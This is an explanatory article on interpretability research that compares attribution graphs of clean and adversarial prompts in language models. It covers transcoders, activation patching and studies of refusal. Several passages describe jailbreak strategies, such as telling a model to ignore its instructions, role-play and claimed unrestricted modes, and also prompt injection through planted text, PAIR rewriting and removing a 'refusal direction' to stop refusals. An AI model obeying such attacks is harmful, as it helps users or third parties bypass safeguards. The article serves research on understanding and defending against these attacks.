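# Comparing attribution graphs of clean and adversarial prompts in language models

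## What adversarial prompts do and why researchers look inside the model

An attribution graph is a map of the internal steps that led from one prompt to one output in a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An adversarial prompt is an input written or altered to make the model misbehave, for instance by answering a request it would normally refuse. Researchers have begun to compare the graph for an ordinary ("clean") prompt with the graph for an adversarial one, to find out which steps changed and which of those changes produced the bad output. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole method on pairs of clean and adversarial prompts.

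### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, but late layers can read what early layers wrote to it.

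Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It consists of many heads, each of which computes how much weight to give every earlier token and copies information from those tokens to the current one. A head computes these weights separately from the information it copies, and standard attribution graphs cover only the copying.

The second part, the MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that one can treat a neuron as a pattern detector that adds a fixed vector to the residual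 stream, scaled by how well the input fits the pattern.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix. Only this position has access to the whole prompt, because attention at each position covers only that position and earlier ones. The multiplication gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Because the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each component (setting aside a rescaling step). This makes it much easier to measure how much each component contributed.

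### Neurons and features

Researchers have to decide what counts as a step before they can say which step changed. For several years, most people in the field thought neurons were a bad choice, though an obvious one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they would learn very little from finding it active on a jailbreak.

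The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five quantities into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rarely active, the network stored more than two, at angles to one another. This caused some interference, but rare quantities are seldom active together. Most concepts are absent from most text, so a real model plausibly does something similar, though Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far the toy results carry over.

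Neurons can also respond to several concepts for reasons other than crowding. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive concepts, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training to predict text therefore favours the mixed neuron even without superposition.

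The field's response was to learn a better set of units. A feature, in this literature, is a learned unit that is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. Bricken and colleagues obtained theirs with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the vector of neuron activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction and each f says how active that feature is. On any one input nearly all the f's are zero. From a layer of 512 neurons they extracted 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely. Circuit tracers use a relative of this network, the transcoder, which imitates what an MLP layer does.

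*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that methods for extracting features can split one concept across several features or merge related concepts into a single feature. This makes it harder to compare two graphs, because a concept could move from one feature to a similar one and appear to have vanished.

The case against neurons has also weakened. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, after the second matrix had mixed the neuron activations together. They used the activations themselves, along with a better method of scoring importance. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were enough to reproduce nearly all of the behaviour with every other MLP neuron held at its average value. Shabalin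 and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 openly released transcoders and found that features closely matching a single neuron made up around half of the active features in late layers. In the model they tested, neurons were about as easy to interpret as learned features at their strongest activations, but they were more mixed at weaker activations and did badly on narrow concepts. For particular two-word phrases, the best-matching learned feature fired most strongly on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, against almost none for neurons. The claim that neurons are too mixed to use therefore looks too strong for late layers, but still roughly right for fine-grained concepts. Most work on attribution graphs uses learned features regardless.

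### Refusal, and the ways around it

After its first round of training, a language model continues whatever text it is given, including text that asks for something dangerous. Developers then train it further so that it refuses some requests. They show it examples of polite refusals and use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training pushes the model towards the kind that rate well. Companies may add separate filters around the model, but the model's own refusals come from the same layers that produce recipes and computer code, so researchers have some hope of finding them in an attribution graph.

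A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Wagle and colleagues used four common strategies: telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, asking it to play a character who has no rules, claiming that it is in a special mode without restrictions, and moving gradually from a harmless subject to a harmful one.

In prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party rather than the user. The attacker plants instructions in something the model will process for the user, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, and the model follows them as if the user had written them. The action may be ordinary, such as forwarding a message, and wrong only because of who asked for it, so refusal may not be involved at all.

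Small perturbations cause a model to make mistakes rather than disobey. The idea comes from image recognition. Rathi and Yu's *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?* shows a photograph that an image classifier labels "sombrero" with 91% confidence. Adding carefully computed noise, too faint for a person to notice, changes the label to "magnetic compass" with confidence that rounds to 100%. Text has no exact equivalent, because a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount. The closest equivalents are a typo, a swapped synonym or an irrelevant sentence that turns a right answer into a wrong one.

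Some of these attacks are easier to study with paired graphs than others. After a one-word change, the two prompts still line up almost token for token. A jailbreak may add a paragraph and a new subject, in which case much of the graph would change even if the attack failed.

### What simpler tools can show

The simplest way to study adversarial prompts is to run many attacks and count how often they succeed. Users and developers ultimately care about this success rate, and any explanation of the model's internals has to be consistent with it. But the rate can't distinguish a model that failed to detect a harmful request from one that detected it and complied anyway, and these failures probably need different fixes.

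Researchers can learn somewhat more with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether the request is harmful. If a probe still detects harm when the jailbreak succeeds, the activations contained that information, but the model may not have used it. Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe establishes only a correlation between activations and labels. The probe may even have learned the task by itself, which researchers check by training it on randomised labels and seeing how well it still does.

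Work on the "refusal direction" went beyond probing by changing the model's activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) computes the direction by subtracting the average residual-stream vector over harmless instructions from the average over harmful ones. When the researchers removed the direction at every layer and position, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests mostly stopped refusing. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests.

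Later papers suggest that refusal is more complicated. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for different sets of requests. It presents its interventions as tests of what the directions represent and does not make a causal claim. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) studies reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In these models, refusal depended on both the residual stream and the written reasoning, and shifting the activations was less effective when the written reasoning stayed fixed.

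The result most relevant to attribution graphs comes from *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), which studied one multilingual model. Adding a harm-detection direction at layer 10 raised the log-probability of a refusal token by 1.7 at that layer, but the effect faded within about two layers and was gone by layer 18. Applying the same direction throughout generation did produce refusal. An attribution graph covers a single output token, so if refusal in some models builds up over many tokens, one graph will show only part of it.

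Even where a single direction controls refusal, measuring it can show that the refusal signal fell under attack, but not why. An attribution graph might help explain the drop. In the graphs described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the nodes include the prompt's tokens, the active features and the candidate outputs, and weighted edges estimate the direct effect of one node on another. By comparing the graphs of a clean prompt and an adversarial one, a researcher could in principle see whether the features for "harmful request" stayed inactive under attack, or activated as usual but were outweighed by something else.

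### Correlation, intervention and activation patching

If a feature is active on every clean prompt and inactive on every successful jailbreak, the attack may work by suppressing that feature. But the attack may instead have changed the topic, and the new topic may have both suppressed the feature and led to the harmful answer by some other route. In that case, reactivating the feature would not prevent the harmful answer. Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart by observation alone, however many prompts they collect. They need to intervene by changing the feature, keeping the input the same, and checking whether the output changes.

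Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this reasoning to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, and illustrated it with an example from medicine. A drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. To understand the drug, researchers have to separate its direct effect on the disease from its effect through the aspirin. A doctor can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but a researcher can run the same model on the same sentence as often as needed.

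In one of their examples, GPT-2 continued a sentence about a nurse with "he" 0.14 times as often as with "she". Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised this ratio to 13.1. They could then keep "nurse", set one neuron to the value it would have had for "man", and measure how much of the shift went through that neuron.

This is an early form of activation patching, which by 2023 had become a standard tool. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

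1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved clean value.

If the third run moves the answer back towards "Paris", that component carries information that matters. With D as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the usual score is

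(D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

so that 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery.

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, and the results may differ. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that putting clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. If either of two components is enough to trigger refusal, corrupting them one at a time changes nothing, because the other still works, and a careless experimenter would conclude that neither matters. Real models contain such backups. The paper cites a case in which they made up for about 70% of what was lost when the main component failed.

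The method of corrupting the prompt also affects the results. When Zhang and Nanda looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, adding random noise to the subject's name gave peaks two to five times as high as swapping in another name. They suspect the noise puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in ordinary use, and they recommend swapping names instead.

Rathi and Yu patched activations from clean images into runs on adversarial ones. For each of 256 images, they found one neuron that stood out, and restoring its clean activation typically recovered about a fifth of the lost logit difference. Across all the images, they identified 184 different neurons, nearly all in the later layers, and found no general "adversarial" neuron or circuit. They studied a small image classifier, so this is weak evidence about language models, but it is a reason not to expect a single component to explain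 every adversarial prompt.

Researchers still use patching. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), for example, uses it to study how models count letters in words. Patching suits questions with a short right answer and closely matched prompts, because it detects only what differs between the two prompts. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that patching is less suited to open-ended behaviour such as instruction following, since changing the instruction may change the task itself. Jailbreaks pose the same problem, and the two prompts often differ in length as well. Basic patching also scores each component without showing how the components connect, so tracing the connections takes further experiments, one path at a time.

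A researcher can build an attribution graph from a single prompt, without a matched second prompt, and the graph shows many connections at once. However, its edges come from a substitute for the model, and comparing two graphs is still only observation. A pathway that is strong on the clean prompt and weak on the adversarial one is only a candidate cause of the failure until someone alters it in the original model and the output changes as the graphs predict.

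## How a circuit tracer builds an attribution graph

The edges in an attribution graph describe a substitute for the model because the model's own MLP layers are nonlinear. One neuron's effect on another several layers later depends on everything else active at the time, so no single number can describe it. Sparse autoencoders don't solve this problem, because they break up a layer's output, not the computation that produced it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda avoided the problem in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) by building circuits from transcoders, whose features stand in for the computation itself. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic extended this approach and tried it on an 18-layer research model and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most circuit tracers in use today follow their method.

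### Training the transcoder

The recipe starts with a cross-layer transcoder, which researchers train once for each model. At each layer ℓ, an encoder reads the residual-stream vector x(ℓ) at one token position and computes the feature activations:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

Each row of the matrix W_enc is the direction that one feature responds to. Multiplying that row by the input x gives the feature's pre-activation, which measures how well x matches the direction. JumpReLU then sets the feature's activation to zero if the pre-activation is below the feature's threshold, and to the pre-activation otherwise.

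A decoder turns the active features back into an estimate of the MLP's output. In a per-layer transcoder, a feature contributes only to the MLP output of its own layer. In a cross-layer transcoder it also contributes to every later layer, with separate decoder weights for each, so the estimate at layer ℓ adds up contributions from all layers up to that point:

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

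Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the sum of two losses. One is the reconstruction error, meaning the squared distance between the estimate and the real MLP output y(ℓ), summed over layers:

L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

The other penalises activity:

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh( c · ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ · a_i(ℓ) )

Here i runs over the features in a layer, ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ is the norm of feature i's concatenated decoder vectors, and λ and c are constants the researchers choose. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty on a strongly active feature barely grows as its activation rises, so the loss is roughly proportional to the number of active features. Without the decoder norm, training could lower the penalty just by shrinking every activation and enlarging the decoder weights to compensate.

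The two losses conflict, so the trained transcoder is a compromise between them. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features, 235 of them active per token, still had an error of 21.7%. Training also takes a lot of computing. For Google's open Gemma 2 models, Ameisen and colleagues estimated about 210 hours on an H100 (a data-centre GPU) for the 2-billion-parameter version and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion one.

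The extra decoders make the graphs shorter. Models often repeat a signal over many layers, perhaps because the residual stream grows as layers add to it and older information would otherwise fade. On an analogy prompt that asked for Copenhagen's country, a graph built with per-layer transcoders contained a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed these into features at layer 1. In the same comparison, paths from prompt to output averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk that the real model works this way too, in which case the cross-layer graph hides it.

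### A substitute that fits one prompt

The replacement model, which substitutes the transcoder's estimate for every MLP's output, is a working language model but not a very good copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two on passages where the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded trivial cases. The models' top predictions matched about half the time. Errors at one layer distort the input to the next, and the transcoder wasn't trained on such inputs.

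For an attribution graph, the substitute only has to work on one prompt, so researchers can correct it. They run the original model on the prompt, record what happens, and use the recording to build a local replacement model:

- They copy the attention patterns, so each head gives every earlier token the same weight as in the original run, whatever the features do.
- They copy the normalisation denominators. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model divides the vector by a measure of its overall size, which depends on every number in it. Taken from the recording, this divisor is just a constant.
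- At every layer and token position, they add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's estimate.

The substitute network reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly on that prompt. The construction guarantees this, so the match is not evidence that the two networks work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the substitute to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Only experiments can show how far the substitute diverges from the original when someone changes a feature.

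After these corrections, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. Everything between one feature and the next is addition and multiplication by constants, but the constants depend on the prompt. A clean prompt and an adversarial one therefore produce two local replacement models, with different attention patterns, divisors and corrections, and comparing the graphs means comparing these two replacement models.

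### Nodes, edges and a worked sum

The graph has four types of node:

- A feature node is one active feature at one token position. The same feature at two positions gives two nodes.
- An embedding node is the starting vector of one prompt token.
- An error node holds the correction for one layer and position. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the transcoder has no account of where the missing part came from.
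- An output node is the logit of a candidate next token. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, include enough candidates to cover 95% of the probability, up to a limit of ten. They measure each logit relative to the average over the vocabulary.

An edge measures the direct effect of one node on another, leaving out anything that passes through a third node. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

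A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the amount that each unit of it adds to the target's pre-activation. To calculate w, one takes the vectors that the source's decoder writes, carries them through the frozen model to the place where the target reads, and checks how well they line up with the target's encoder direction:

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) e_t

The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer before the target's. The source writes the vector d_s(ℓ) at layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. The Jacobian J is a matrix that describes how a change in the residual stream at the source's position affects the stream at the target's position when attention patterns, divisors and MLP outputs are held constant.

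J is a sum over routes. At each layer, information either stays in the residual stream or travels through an attention head, which multiplies it by the attention weight and a fixed matrix. The weight of a route through attention therefore varies with the prompt, while a route that uses only the residual stream has the same weight on every prompt, apart from the normalisation. If an edge between the same two features weakens under attack, the source may have become less active, or attention may have carried less of its signal. The edge weight alone doesn't distinguish these, so it helps to record a_s and w separately.

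Software does this calculation backwards, starting from the target. Hanna and Ameisen describe inserting the target's encoder vector at the point where the target reads its input, then running one backward pass, the same procedure that computes gradients in training. Multiplying the resulting gradient at each earlier node by what that node wrote gives the edge weight. One pass yields every edge into one target, so the total computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. They stop at the 7,500 most influential features. Building a graph then takes seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model.

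Adding up all the edges into a feature gives its pre-activation exactly. Suppose a target feature has a threshold of 0.5 and three incoming edges:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 4 | 0.5 | +2.0 |
| Feature B | 3 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Error node | – | – | +0.3 |
| Sum | | | 1.1 |

The error node has no activation, so its contribution comes directly from the missing part of the MLP's output. The sum of 1.1 is above the threshold, so the target is active.

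If B rose to 5 on an adversarial version of the prompt, it would subtract 2.0, and the sum would drop to 0.3. The target would switch off because B inhibits it, even though the prompt still drives it through A. If B instead stayed at 3 and A fell to zero, the sum would be −0.9, and the target would switch off because the prompt had stopped driving it. The target's activation would be zero in both cases.

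The pre-activation is more useful, since 0.3 and −0.9 can both be split exactly into contributions from their sources. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to image-generating diffusion models, decomposes the pre-activation partly for this reason. A researcher who suspects a particular feature can therefore trace its inputs even on a prompt where it never fired.

### Pruning by influence on the output

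A raw graph is too large to read. With around a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Most of them barely affect the answer, so the next step is to remove the least important ones. A node's direct edges to the output are a poor measure of its importance, because an early feature may affect the output entirely through a chain of later ones.

The method of Ameisen and colleagues measures influence along whole paths of edges. It takes the absolute value of each edge weight, then rescales the weights of the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. In the first version of the example above, the absolute contributions total 3.5, so A's share is 2.0/3.5, or 0.57, B's is 0.34 and the error node's is 0.09. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If the target supplied half of the input to an output token, A's influence on that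 token through this path would be 0.57 × 0.5, or about 0.29.

If M is the matrix of all these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A node's score is its influence on the output nodes, weighted by their probabilities. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring nodes that together account for 80% of the total. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share by the influence of the node it points to, and keeps the edges that account for 98%.

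Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand. The thresholds typically reduce the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, but the graph then explains roughly 20% less of the behaviour. Changing the thresholds can change the graph considerably. For one short prompt, the graph had 55 nodes at the default setting and 236 when the researchers kept 95% of the influence.

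Using absolute values also matters for adversarial prompts, because a feature with a strong negative effect then ranks as high as one with an equally strong positive effect. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, but this would discard the edge from B in the example, and such inhibition is one of the main things a comparison of graphs is meant to find. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses a cruder rule that drops any edge whose weight is close to zero. This rule is easy to compute, but it keeps strong edges into nodes that don't affect the answer.

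People do the rest by hand. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it promotes, then merge features that play the same role into a supernode. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the prompt gives the name of a fictional organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by a bracket and the letter N, and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". Three separate features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but the researchers merged them because only the word's first letter mattered here. The simplified graph shows three paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the letters D, A and G, and from there to the answer. The researchers also tried clustering features automatically, but none of their methods could produce all the groupings they needed. Two researchers might well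 group the features differently, which matters when interpreting a supernode's reported disappearance in a comparison of graphs.

### What the graph leaves out

The word "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model directs its attention, which the graph can't show because the attention patterns came from the recording. In some cases, leaving out attention omits everything of interest. When a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". Simple models do this with attention heads that look for the token that followed the same word earlier. Haiku's graph had edges from "Sally" features directly to the output "Sally", which are accurate but don't explain how the model retrieved the name. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the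 end of the Second World War traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but didn't show how the model had identified B as correct. In a separate investigation, the researchers found three features that fire on the correct option, and their interventions showed that these features were crucial.

This limitation may be a serious problem for studying prompt injection. If a planted instruction works by drawing attention away from the user's request, the graph would show the instruction's features feeding the output but not how they came to dominate. Extending the method to attention is hard because an attention score depends on two positions. The tracer has to attribute each score to pairs of features, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, now offers a version that traces attention,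 but the standard method still freezes attention.

Inactive features are also missing by default. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active unless suppressed, and features for well-known people suppress them. When the model wrongly treats an unfamiliar name as familiar, the explanation is a feature that did not fire. There are tens of millions of inactive features, too many to add to the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant ones by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active on at least one of the two. This supports using paired graphs in general, because the clean prompt supplies a short list of features that could have been active on the adversarial one. A feature inactive on both prompts will still be missed, even if it would have prevented the failure.

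The graph also contains error nodes, which influence other nodes but can't be interpreted. Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request whose letters and capitals the attacker had scrambled. Nearly every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node, so the graph showed refusal features active at the start of the reply but not what had activated them. Unusual text is rare in a transcoder's training data, so adversarial prompts will probably have larger errors than clean ones. A pathway could then seem to vanish under attack when the transcoder had only failed to reconstruct it. Checking whether the error nodes' share of influence rose from the clean graph to the adversarial one would catch the worst cases.

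### Other ways to build the graph

Outside Anthropic, many researchers use per-layer transcoders, which are simpler to train and take up less memory. Hanna and Ameisen used a set for Qwen-3 with 163,840 features in each layer. The equations are the same as before, except that each source feature has one decoder vector instead of several. Paths through per-layer transcoders are longer, and each step is another chance to run into an error node. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens. On one prompt, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer ones. They found that cross-layer transcoders performed at least as well as per-layer ones for the same training compute, but said that per-layer transcoders, and even raw neurons, can produce useful results.

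Yang and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3, a model that takes images as well as text. The transcoders keep the 48 largest activations in each layer at each position and set the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty on activity. This makes training more stable but complicates comparisons. A feature can drop out of the top 48 because other features rose, even if its own pre-activation didn't change. It would then look suppressed, but the graph would have no negative edge to explain why.

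Most open work on these graphs uses *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025), a library that combines tools for computing, displaying and testing feature circuits that had been scattered across several libraries. Hanna and Piotrowski built it as research fellows at Anthropic, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. It uses pre-trained transcoders, so for a while outsiders were largely limited to models that had them.

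*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) provides code for training cross-layer transcoders, since Anthropic has not released its own. Draye and colleagues trained a transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model with 16 layers. Training on 300 million tokens of text took 17 hours on eight H100s. The model's recorded activations would have filled about 20 terabytes, so they compressed them to around 4, with some loss of precision. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 across GPT-2 and the Llama model. They also tried training directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable. To compute the graphs, they pass the finished transcoder to circuit-tracer. The Llama model has only about a billion parameters, so training a cross-layer transcoder for a large open model would take much more compute.

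Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, avoid that bill by dropping the transcoder. The nodes in their graphs are the MLP neurons themselves. To make the model linear, they replace each nonlinear function with the multiplier it had on the prompt. Neurons in Llama models, for example, apply a function that multiplies x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1 that itself depends on x. Holding σ(x) at its recorded value leaves an ordinary multiplication. Where the network multiplies two signals together, they halve the gradient, so that the total attribution stays the same from layer to layer. Each neuron's score is then

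attribution = activation × gradient of the target

where the target is the sum of the logits of the five likeliest next tokens. The graph keeps only neurons that score above 0.5% of that sum.

The method uses no transcoder, so it has no reconstruction error and no error nodes, which would be an advantage on the scrambled malware request. It still freezes attention patterns. It also drops neurons with small scores, so a neuron silenced by an attack would not appear in the graph. The frozen multipliers are exact only at the recorded activations, which limits what can be predicted from the graph about larger changes.

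ADAG also automates the labelling. For each neuron, it computes which prompt tokens contributed to the activation and which outputs the neuron promoted, then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. One language model writes a description of each group, and another tries to predict the group's behaviour from the description alone. On prompts that asked for the capital of the state containing a given city, the predictions correlated with the true values at 0.77 for input tokens and 0.81 for outputs. Human-written labels scored 0.78 and 0.65. The scores may be lower on less well-understood tasks, but people can't label every graph in a study that needs hundreds.

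### Neurons or learned features as nodes

Whether neurons make good nodes depends partly on how one measures them. In the neuron-circuit study that preceded ADAG, Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues had found that both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders did substantially better than neurons on interpretability and reconstruction. But their neuron baseline set every activation below a cut-off to zero, which damages the model's computation in a way that ADAG does not.

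The argument became public on October 15, 2026, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability startup, published an essay titled "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". He claimed that most neurons in modern language models already have one main meaning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted much of the essay on his blog thezvi, gives the central figures from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative.)

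Cammarata was revising his own work from 2023, when he was at OpenAI and managed to interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The Hindustan Times reported that, with current AI tools, he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. Mowshowitz warns against reading this as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, since the figures are not directly comparable.

Cammarata argues, in part, that earlier researchers, himself included, gave up too soon. He now thinks that a famous neuron in an image model, which fired on both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, detects a V shape, though for years people cited it as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts. In a language model, he found a neuron that fired on "pr", on some encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. He attributes most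 of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually acquires related meanings. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If he is right, superposition plays a much smaller role than the field has assumed.

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the 2024 transcoder paper, called the work interesting but thought it defined a single meaning too loosely. Several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. He also doubted that describing what each neuron mostly does would give a complete picture, because a neuron might do something quite different in combination with others. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical companion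 paper.

Nanda's complaint about definitions matters when comparing graphs. If the neuron that detects both "iy" and "do it yourself" is active on a clean prompt for one reason and on the adversarial version for the other, the graphs will show a shared node where the model is doing two different things. Learned features tend to have the opposite problem, with one concept split among several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became narrower as the transcoder grew.

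Even if the 90% figure is correct, about 20 neurons in a circuit of 200 would have no single main job, and these might be the ones an attack exploits. Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that neurons are more mixed at weaker activations raises a similar concern, because a neuron's "main" meaning is a poor guide to what its weaker activations represent. On current evidence, neurons look like the better choice when strange text fills the transcoder graph with error nodes, and learned features look better when the attack depends on a narrow concept. Where a good transcoder already exists, building both graphs takes little extra work, and a pathway that changes in both is a stronger candidate for an intervention than a pathway that changes in only one graph.

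## How two attribution graphs are matched and measured against each other

To compare two attribution graphs, a researcher must first choose a clean prompt and an output token, line up texts of different lengths, and decide when nodes in the two graphs count as the same. Published studies make these choices differently, and the resulting numbers depend heavily on them.

### The clean prompt and the output token

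Wagle and colleagues pair a jailbreak with a harmless clean prompt, such as a question about cooking. The two prompts differ in wording, usually in subject, and in whether the request is harmful, and any of these differences could change the graph. A model's refusal features are also unlikely to activate on a request for a cake recipe, and a feature that is inactive on the clean prompt can't be less active on the adversarial one. This design can therefore hardly detect an attack that works by switching refusal off. One of the measures is called "safety suppression", but in one pair that Wagle and colleagues examined closely, they concluded that the lost features mostly had to do with writing recipes.

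*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) starts from a harmful request that the model refuses, then uses PAIR, an automated attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt until the target model complies. The underlying request is the same in both prompts. Refusal features are active on the original, so comparing the two graphs can show whether they are still active on the rewritten version. This looks like the better design for jailbreaks. Rewriting may still add new material, such as a fictional story, so it would help to add a third graph for a harmless request set in the same story. Features that appear in the graphs of both story prompts probably come from the story rather than the jailbreak.

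*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed and edits the model's weights, for example so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, then compares the graphs from before and after the edit. It doesn't study attacks, but much of its arithmetic also applies to comparisons of clean and adversarial prompts. Because the transcoder learned to imitate the unedited model, its replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact. In an adversarial comparison, only the text changes, so the features keep their meaning.

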